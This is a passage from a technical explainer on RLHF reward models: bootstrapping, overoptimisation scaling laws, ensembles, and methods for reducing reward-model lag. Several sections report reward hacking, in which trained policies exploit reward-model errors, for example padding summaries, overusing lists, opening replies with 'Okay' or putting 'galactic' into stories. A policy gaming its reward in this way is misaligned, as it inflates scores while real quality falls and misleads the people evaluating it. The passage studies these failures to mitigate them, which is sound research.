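If every labeller prefers X, no finite weight fits the labels perfectly, so w keeps rising. But the updates shrink as the predicted probability of X being preferred approaches 100%. At w = 10, the next update adds less than 0.000005 to w, compared with 0.98 in the two-state critic.

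Old data still affect what the reward model converges to. As in the λ = 1 case, training finds the best fit to the responses in the training data, which may be a poor fit to the policy's newer responses.

The table compares the networks in a typical pipeline with DQN's critic and with two less common kinds of reward model.

| Network | Function approximation | Data from another policy | Targets that contain its own estimates |
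|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's critic | Yes | Yes, from the replay buffer | Yes |
| PPO's value network | Yes | Slightly, as PPO reuses each batch for several updates | Only if the λ for its targets is below 1 |
| Ordinary reward model | Yes | Usually | No |
| Reward model trained on its own labels | Yes | Depends on how old the responses are | Yes |
| Process reward model with bootstrapped targets | Yes | Depends on how old the solutions are | Yes |

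A reward model that doesn't bootstrap can still supply rewards to a critic that has the full triad. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses such a system under the heading "A Deadlier Triad". A classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output is the reward for an off-policy, bootstrapped critic. The classifier is trained alongside the policy, with examples of the agent's behaviour drawn from a replay buffer, so the critic learns from a changing and imperfect reward on top of its own instability. The classifier itself doesn't bootstrap, because its labels, expert or agent, don't come from its own predictions. Standard RLHF avoids this combination because PPO trains its value network on fresh responses and GRPO has no value network.

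### Process rewards learned from bootstrapped targets

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. It can be trained without bootstrapping if people label the steps, or if a program completes each partial solution many times and counts how often the final answer is correct. Training does involve bootstrapping if the target for one step includes the model's own estimate for a later step.

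In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a process reward model for mathematics this way. The target is the sum of the rewards for the next one, two or three steps and the model's discounted estimate of what follows. They clamp this sum to between 0 and 1.

Clamping keeps targets from growing without limit but does not make them correct. In the two-state example, suppose w starts at 0.1 and training clamps each target for A to the same range. At first w grows by 9.8% per update, as before. Once w passes about 0.5, the target reaches the limit of 1, and w then approaches 1. State A ends up with the highest possible score, although its true value is 0.

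TDRM leaves much less room for this because every step also has an outside label marking it correct or incorrect. With the published settings, a correct step earns a reward of at least 1, so its one-step target is always clamped to 1, whatever the model estimates for the next step. In one-step training, the model's estimates can therefore affect the targets only for steps labelled incorrect. When training a policy, Zhang and colleagues also combine the process reward with a rule-based check of the final answer.

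The resulting models improved the selection of the best answer from many samples by up to 6.6%, and tree search over partial solutions by up to 23.7%. But the outside labels dominate the targets, so these results are little evidence of how a process reward model would behave if it were trained mainly on its own estimates.

### Reward models that produce their own labels

A reward model also bootstraps if it decides which response is better and then trains on that decision. In the one-weight example, it would label X as preferred whenever w is above 0, and the update would become

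w ← w + α(1 − σ(w))

Suppose w starts at 0.1, where the model gives X a 52.5% chance of being preferred. With α = 0.1, its prediction reaches about 90% after 100 updates and about 99% after 1,000, although only 75% of people prefer X. If w starts at −0.1, this small initial error makes the model just as confident that Y is better, and no later label can reverse the result.

The model could instead train on its own probabilities, without rounding them to a definite choice. The target is then σ(w), the same as the prediction, so the average update is zero and the model keeps its initial preference, even if that preference is wrong.

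The loop can also run through a second network. *Approximating two value functions instead of one* (2019) counts a Q-learning variant as having the whole triad even though its Q network takes its targets from a separate value network and no longer trains directly towards its own output. A reward model would likewise still depend on its own judgements if it learned from a second judge trained on the reward model's labels. A frozen, separately trained judge can pass on its mistakes, but the reward model cannot change them. New human labels do not create bootstrapping either, even if the policy wrote the responses, because people still decide the labels.

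Self-labelling does not reproduce the runaway growth of the two-state critic. Over 100 updates, the critic's weight grows more than 11,000-fold, while the self-labelled model's weight rises from 0.1 to about 2.2 and its predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. A limit like the one in the Atari experiments would easily detect the critic's growth, but it would not flag the self-labelled model. That model's training loss would also look excellent, falling from 0.64 to about 0.01 as the model became more confident. Only labels from another source could show that its predictions differed from people's judgments.

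GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves its reward-based update unchanged. But if the reward model ranks a worse response above a better one, GRPO makes the worse response more probable, even if the scores stay small.

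## A frozen reward model scored against a larger one

A frozen reward model keeps its mistakes throughout policy training, so the policy has plenty of time to learn to exploit them. Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of the policy's responses at many points during training. Asking people each time would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second, larger reward model instead of human judgments.

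### The gold-model experiment

The larger model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels in the usual way. Each was a proxy for the gold model, just as a normal reward model is a proxy for human judgement. They kept 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing only.

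Two methods then optimised responses against each proxy. The first, best-of-n sampling, involves no further training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The second was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The gold model scored the results of both methods but was not used in the optimisation.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's highest-scoring response was about a tornado. The proxy scored it at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring response was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Single prompts are erratic in this way. Averaged over many prompts, the proxy score keeps rising as the number of responses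 grows, while the gold score rises and then falls.

This design makes thousands of measurements practical, but it covers only the mismatch between the proxy and its labels. It leaves out the error that arises when human labels differ from what people want.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 60,000. With R as the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

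best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Under the best-of-n law, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

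The PPO curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using samples of up to 1,000 responses, before they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The law predicted the new results well.

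PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. At equal proxy scores, the two look much more alike, although PPO reaches a higher peak gold score.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given KL distance from its starting point. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending training early would, although this result may depend on the PPO settings.

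### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For PPO, one value of α fitted every proxy size, so the benefit of a larger reward model was slower erosion. The peak remained, but it came later and was higher.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

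More labels also helped, but only if they were new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas a single pass over 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the number of labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the gain in quality cannot exceed

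σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The most that a policy can do with the labels is therefore to pick the best of the relevant responses among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

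To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score in best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula.

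Multiplying the number of labels by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40%. If the formula holds, ten times as many labels justify increasing the permitted KL divergence by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed policy had already written, and have not yet tested the law by training a policy.

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO law also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The law's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

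### The best of 16 noisy scores

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores would appear even if the reward model had no bias. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent standard normal variables. The policy generates 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

1. The variances of quality and error add up, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.
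2. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The best score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The chosen response has an average quality of 1.25.

The reward model overestimates the chosen response by 1.25, although its average error over all 16 responses is zero. This is the same winner's curse that affects critics.

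A more accurate reward model reduces the effect. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the best score averages 1.97 and the quality behind it 1.58. In general, for normally distributed quality and error that each average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

In this model, more selection always improves the result. With 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. The overestimate has grown from 1.25 to 2.29, but so has the quality. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula and likewise concluded that independent normal error can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls.

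### Heavy-tailed errors

One possible explanation is that extreme errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

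Suppose the starting policy produces a response that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points once in a billion attempts. If training raises that probability to 1%, the average reward rises by about 10 points, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting policy. If the probability of an error falls with the cube of its size, errors of a million points occur once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 points, at a divergence of 0.0003. If scores instead followed a standard normal distribution, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

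A policy can therefore stay very close to its starting point and earn a very high reward while its responses are no better than before. The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. However, Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and quality are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

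Heavy-tailed errors could also make quality rise and then fall. A high score still indicates quality when selection is moderate. Under extreme selection, almost every winning score is high because of a huge error, so the winners' average quality falls back to the starting policy's level. Independent errors would not push it below that level.

To test whether real reward models behave this way, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so it cannot rule out heavy tails, but it gives no reason to think that heavy tails caused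 the fall in the gold-model experiment.

### Errors on unfamiliar responses

Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are probably not independent. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre responses, so average quality cannot rise above 1 under extreme selection.

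Quality falls steadily only if the reward model gives higher scores to something that makes responses worse. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. Longer answers may always be better in the training data, and the reward model may keep giving them higher scores at lengths where they are no longer better.

Suppose an answer's true quality is L − L²/8, where L is its length in hundreds of words. A straight line fitted to training answers that all have fewer than 100 words has a slope of 0.875. At 400 words, the line predicts a quality of 3.5, but the true value is 2, the maximum. At 800 words, it predicts 7, but the true value is 0. If length grows in proportion to d, true quality follows the best-of-n law exactly, with α = 1 and β = 1/8. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, so the law's good fit does not prove that this one is responsible.

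Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They sorted the responses a policy wrote during training by whether they contained any token that would be out of place in the reward model's training data, then paired each with a response from the starting policy. When the policy's response contained no such token, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs, about as often as on its test set. Agreement dropped to 58.10%, not far above chance, when the response contained at least one. The share of responses with unfamiliar tokens grew as training went on.

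This is the reward model's form of critic lag. Lower accuracy alone would only slow improvement, but quality falls if the mistakes also favour worse responses, and training pushes the policy towards those responses.

### Ensembles as the counterpart of twin critics

TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried the same idea with five reward models. All five trained on the same data, from the same pretrained language model, and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. There were three ways to combine their scores:

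- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

Suppose four reward models score a response at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth mistakenly scores it at 3.0. The mean is 1.40, so the mistake still raises the policy's reward. The worst-case score, which is the lowest of the five, is 0.90. The uncertainty-weighted score, which subtracts 0.5 times the variance from the mean, is 1.08.

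The experiment followed the gold-model design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses and 44-million-parameter proxies, neither cautious method overoptimised, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

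Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. Disagreement within the ensemble also changed as the theory would suggest. With noisy labels, its variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximised the mean, but rose by only about 20% when the policy was penalised for disagreement.

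These results depend on the models making different mistakes. If all five had scored the bad response at 3.0, every method of combining their scores would have returned 3.0.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used human preference data to test how much reward models' mistakes differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

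All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preference data, but they disagreed about a policy's best responses. When two models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, which matters because Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from such models.

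Reward models, unlike critics, need their scores put on a common scale before the minimum is taken. Their scores have no natural zero, so one model could happen to score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others and always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

On Reddit summaries, single reward models achieved a best-of-n win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members did not. But when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the ensembles with separate pretraining, some undesirable patterns still became more common. The share of assistant answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length. In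 a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely. The members of each ensemble made the same mistake, so it could not be detected from disagreement among them.

The best-of-16 example shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the quality of the chosen response from 1.25 to 1.61. If the models share half of their error variance, the quality reaches only 1.40, and even an infinitely large ensemble would reach only 1.44. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) generalizes this argument. A policy trained on an ensemble converges to the one that suits the ensemble's average reward, so if that average is biased, the policy is too.

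The two sets of experiments are compatible. Random label flips, as in the noisy runs of Coste and colleagues, contain no consistent pattern for all five models to learn, but human preferences do contain such patterns. For example, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the data. The more pessimistic result is therefore probably the better guide to practice.

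### Keeping the policy to familiar tokens

Dai and colleagues borrowed a different remedy from offline reinforcement learning, which is to assign a low value to actions that are missing from the data. In that setting, an agent learns from a fixed set of past experience and cannot try anything new, so its critic may badly overrate the missing actions. A frozen reward model is in a similar position because it receives no new labels.

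Their method is called behaviour-supported policy optimisation. The reward model keeps its original language-modelling layer alongside the new scoring layer, and learns to predict the next token in its own training responses as well as to score them. A token counts as supported if this predicted probability is above a tiny threshold. During policy training, the target for the value of choosing token a after text s is

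r + γQ(s', a') if the token is supported

Qmin if it is not

where Qmin is the lowest possible value. An unsupported token therefore looks as bad as possible, however highly the reward model would score the finished response.

The penalty on an unsupported token also affects the values of the tokens before it, because this target contains a later estimate. Suppose a supported token leads to a response worth 2 points 90% of the time and to an unsupported token 10% of the time. If the minimum value is −5 and γ is 1, the supported token has a value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. The penalty doesn't change any values for a policy that uses only supported tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to any departure from the starting policy, including departures that the reward model can judge well.

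Dai and colleagues compared behaviour-supported optimisation with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the reward and two cautious ensembles of four models. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, the policy 7 billion and the proxies up to 2.7 billion. The gold score eventually fell with most of the alternatives. It reached its highest level with behaviour-supported optimisation, and kept rising at KL divergences where policies with a KL penalty had begun to get worse.

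The method cannot correct mistakes on familiar responses, where the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about one pair in four. It also rejects good responses that use unfamiliar tokens, which limits the policy to the kinds of responses people have already labelled. For unfamiliar prompts, there may be no responses that the reward model can score reliably.

### Patching the reward during training

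The failure also occurs in much newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on two tasks that no program can check, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, and the writing one from readers' preferences between stories. The researchers measured quality with separate benchmarks.

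When a frozen reward model supplied the only reward, its score rose throughout the 200 training steps, while both benchmark scores peaked and then declined. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Using multi-turn conversations between the policy and a simulated patient did not prevent the decline.

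Baldo and colleagues responded with a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model frozen and changes the reward around it:

1. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and their reward scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to a list.
2. A second language model checks every training response against the whole list. Each penalty that applies costs 0.5 points.
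3. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

The table shows the benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Reward used in training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Writing, best | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

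Dynalize produced better responses than the ordinary runs, although its reward-model scores were lower (0.92 against 1.00 in counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 in writing, averaged over late checkpoints). Stopping the ordinary runs at their best point would not have matched it. Both benchmark scores still fell slightly after their peaks with Dynalize, and the method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several responses.

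Language models also scored the counselling benchmark, and the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties, which could have favoured Dynalize. A different judge, Kimi-K3, gave Dynalize a similar advantage, with final scores of 4.06 against 3.54. No people rated the results.

Adding penalties also makes the reward nonstationary, since the same response can earn less at step 100 than it did at step 50. Penalties don't fix the reward model's own errors, so Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix those directly. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs, in which the preferred response had a high score and no penalties and the other had at least one penalty. They added these to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the counselling reward model and started policy training again.

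The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, at 78.61% against 78.48%. The score it gave again rose throughout training, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Most of the penalties Dynalize produced with the new reward model were for habits that had not appeared on the first list. Retraining had fixed some of the known errors, but the reward model was then frozen again, and the policy found others.

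## Old preference labels reweighted for a changed policy

When the policy changes, the old preference labels remain correct but increasingly cover responses that the policy is unlikely to write. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat this as an off-policy problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They periodically retrain the reward model on its original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. Their policies improved considerably, but their ablations suggest that most of the gain came from a separate change to the reference point of the KL penalty.

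### The wrong fit, even with unlimited data

Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training therefore has to accept some errors, and it makes them smallest where the model has the most data. If a model could represent preferences exactly, enough labels would teach it the right score for every response the starting policy might write, and a later change in the policy would do no harm.

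In the earlier answer-length example, where true quality was L − L²/8, the best straight line for answers of up to 100 words has a slope of 0.875, so longer answers score higher. For answers of 500 to 600 words, the slope is −0.375, so shorter answers score higher. Collecting more labels on short answers would only make the estimate of 0.875 more precise.

Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right output for each input does not. Let θ₀ be the reward model's best parameters for the starting policy's responses, and θ* the best ones for the current policy's. On the current policy's responses, the average losses satisfy

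loss(θ₀) ≥ loss(θ*)

because θ* is by definition the best fit there. More of the old data brings the reward model closer to θ₀, not θ*. The policy update relies on the reward model's scores, so it generally stays wrong too, however many labels there are.

### The weight for a preference pair

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the example's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one.

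If π₀ wrote the training responses, the probability of drawing a particular labelled pair is

P(x) × π₀(y⁺|x) × π₀(y⁻|x) × P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻)

For the current policy π, only the two middle terms change. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the preference cancel in the ratio, which leaves

w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / ( π₀(y⁺|x) π₀(y⁻|x) )

Suppose the current policy is four times as likely as the old one to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one. Then w = 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the pair counts double. The calculation uses only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the old responses, so it requires no new responses or labels.

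Reweighting requires that the old policy could have written anything the current one might write. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, but a finite dataset may still contain nothing like the new responses. If every labelled answer has fewer than 100 words, no weighting can recover the slope for answers of 500 words.

### Why long responses make the weights unusable

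The weight for a pair is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the policies multiply. Suppose that at every token the old policy chose between two options with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each token contributes a factor of 1.2 or 0.8. This is a small change, with a KL divergence of about 1 over a 50-token response.

On the old data, the average weight is 1 at any length, but the average squared weight is 1.04 to the power of the number of tokens. Dividing the number of pairs by the average squared weight gives a common estimate of how many equally weighted pairs would be as informative. The table shows this estimate for 278,496 pairs, the size of Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation dataset.

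| Tokens in each response | Median weight | Average squared weight | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 50 | About 5,500 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 2,551 | About 110 |
| 500 | 0.000000001 | 10¹⁷ | Fewer than 1 |

Most pairs have almost no effect on training, while a few rare ones dominate it. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches θ* as the number of labels grows, but their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight. In this example, that weight is about 83 million for 50-token responses.

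Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language experiments. They replace the ratio with a version that cannot exceed 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. Since 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, no pair can count more than 0.23% above its original weight. A pair that has become a million times less probable keeps 98.6% of its original weight. They compare this exponent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in 106-token responses. But a pair has 212 tokens, so a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, which would flatten the weights less than theirs does.

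Flattening solves the variance problem by removing almost all of the correction.

### A demonstration in two dimensions

The full correction works well in a small problem where Ackermann and colleagues could use the weights without flattening them. The policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square. The starting policy's choices are spread around the centre. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too few to reproduce the surface.

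At first the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's actions well. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy. After three rounds of policy training, the policy was close to optimal, whereas ordinary PPO had stagnated.

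This supports the covariate-shift account, but in a favorable setting. The starting policy's samples covered the area the later policies moved into, and each action had two coordinates instead of dozens of tokens.

### Results on summaries and chat

The language experiments use the gold-model design, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Each stage of policy training lasts 100,000 samples. At the start of every stage after the first, the method does three things:

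1. It retrains the reward model on the original pairs with the flattened weights.
2. It makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
3. It resets PPO's value network and optimiser.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a direct alignment method.

| Model and task | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
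|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Reddit summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries (GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

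The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages, and the other rows are single runs. The gains are much smaller on chat than on summaries. For Pythia 1B, the third stage slightly lowered the chat result, and for Qwen, the full method beat DPO by less than two points. With Pythia 2.8B, two stages were not enough to match DPO on summaries.

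The improvement does not depend on one particular judge. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. Retraining the reward model twice added little time, increasing the total running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

### What causes the gain

Ackermann and colleagues tested two of the changes separately on Pythia 1B summaries. They ran each version once and kept the original reward model in both tests.

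| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference provided 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method, with no change to the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points may not come from the weights either. Retraining can produce a reward model with different mistakes even on the same data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models often rate a policy's best responses differently. A new reward model could therefore stop rewarding some of the habits that the policy learned from the old one. The ablations do not include the obvious control, which is retraining with every weight equal to 1.

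The 4.2 points could also be partly noise. In another set of single runs without the cap on the ratio, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. All four beat PPO's 64.4%, but stronger corrections showed no sign of helping. The dip at 0.003 suggests that runs can differ by several points by chance.

Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty overall, so Ackermann and colleagues checked whether a smaller penalty coefficient β would work as well. They tried values from 0.05 down to 0.001. Some improved PPO's gold score, but none matched the full method.

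### Why moving the KL reference might help

Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference because the penalty should keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and reweighting is meant to make the reward model accurate near the latest policy. This cannot explain the 7.9 points, because the version of PPO with that result kept the old reward model.

ProRL, a method for long training runs on tasks with checkable answers, uses the same kind of reset. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the accumulated penalty for drifting from a fixed reference eventually outweighs the reward and stalls training. With β = 0.05, a response that is e⁴⁰ times as probable under the policy as under the reference loses 2 points of reward. Once the latest policy becomes the reference, the penalty for that response drops to zero and the policy can continue to move.

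Resets can help even when the reward is correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the starting policy needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. Training with REINFORCE and a fixed reference raises the average reward but first makes the optimal response exponentially rare. The policy then learns very slowly because it almost never produces the response it needs to learn from. Strong regularisation towards a reference that moves with the policy avoids this because each stage makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. The proof of convergence covers a simplified class of policies, not full language models.

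Resets may also affect which of the reward model's errors the policy encounters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploitable errors are often sharp peaks, where a tiny change in a response produces a large jump in its score. If true quality changes smoothly, such a peak must be a mistake. In their experiments on Reddit summaries, reference resets led the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and it does not rule out regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

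On this last account, resets reduce the damage from reward-model lag by changing which outputs the policy produces, without changing what the reward model has learned. The language results are therefore good evidence for moving the reference but weak evidence for reweighting old labels. They do not refute the covariate-shift account of lag, because the flattened weights barely test it.

### A new reward model makes the value network stale

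Replacing the reward model and the KL reference changes the rewards that PPO's value network has learned to predict, even for responses the policy has generated many times. The value network is PPO's actual critic, so updating the reward model to reduce its lag behind the policy makes the critic lag behind the new rewards.

Suppose two responses earned 3.5 and 2.5 under the old reward model, and the value network correctly predicted an average of 3. Their advantages were +0.5 and −0.5. The new reward model scores both responses 2 points lower. If the value network still predicts 3, the advantages become −1.5 and −2.5, and PPO pushes down the probability of both responses, including the better one. Like other errors in the value network, the outdated prediction makes the update noisier and, if PPO bootstraps, can also bias it.

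Ackermann and colleagues therefore discard the value network's parameters each time the reward model changes. They also reset the optimiser, because its running averages of past gradients do not suit the new reward.

The new value network then learns from scratch. Its loss was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples of a stage, and retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples gave significantly worse results than retraining every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the policy spends too much of such a short stage learning from a poor critic. Shorter stages also change the KL reference more often, so the critic may not account for the whole difference.

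GRPO has no value network that can become outdated, and lowering every score by 2 points does not change its comparisons within each group. The method still improved results with GRPO on Pythia 6.9B, so its benefit does not depend on resetting a critic.

### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model) also tries to refresh the reward model without new labels, but much faster. Huang, Xia and colleagues (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, 2026) give the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numerical representations the policy computes as it processes text. They found that these states were more alike for responses with the same preference label than for responses with different labels, especially in the later layers.

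Each training step works as follows:

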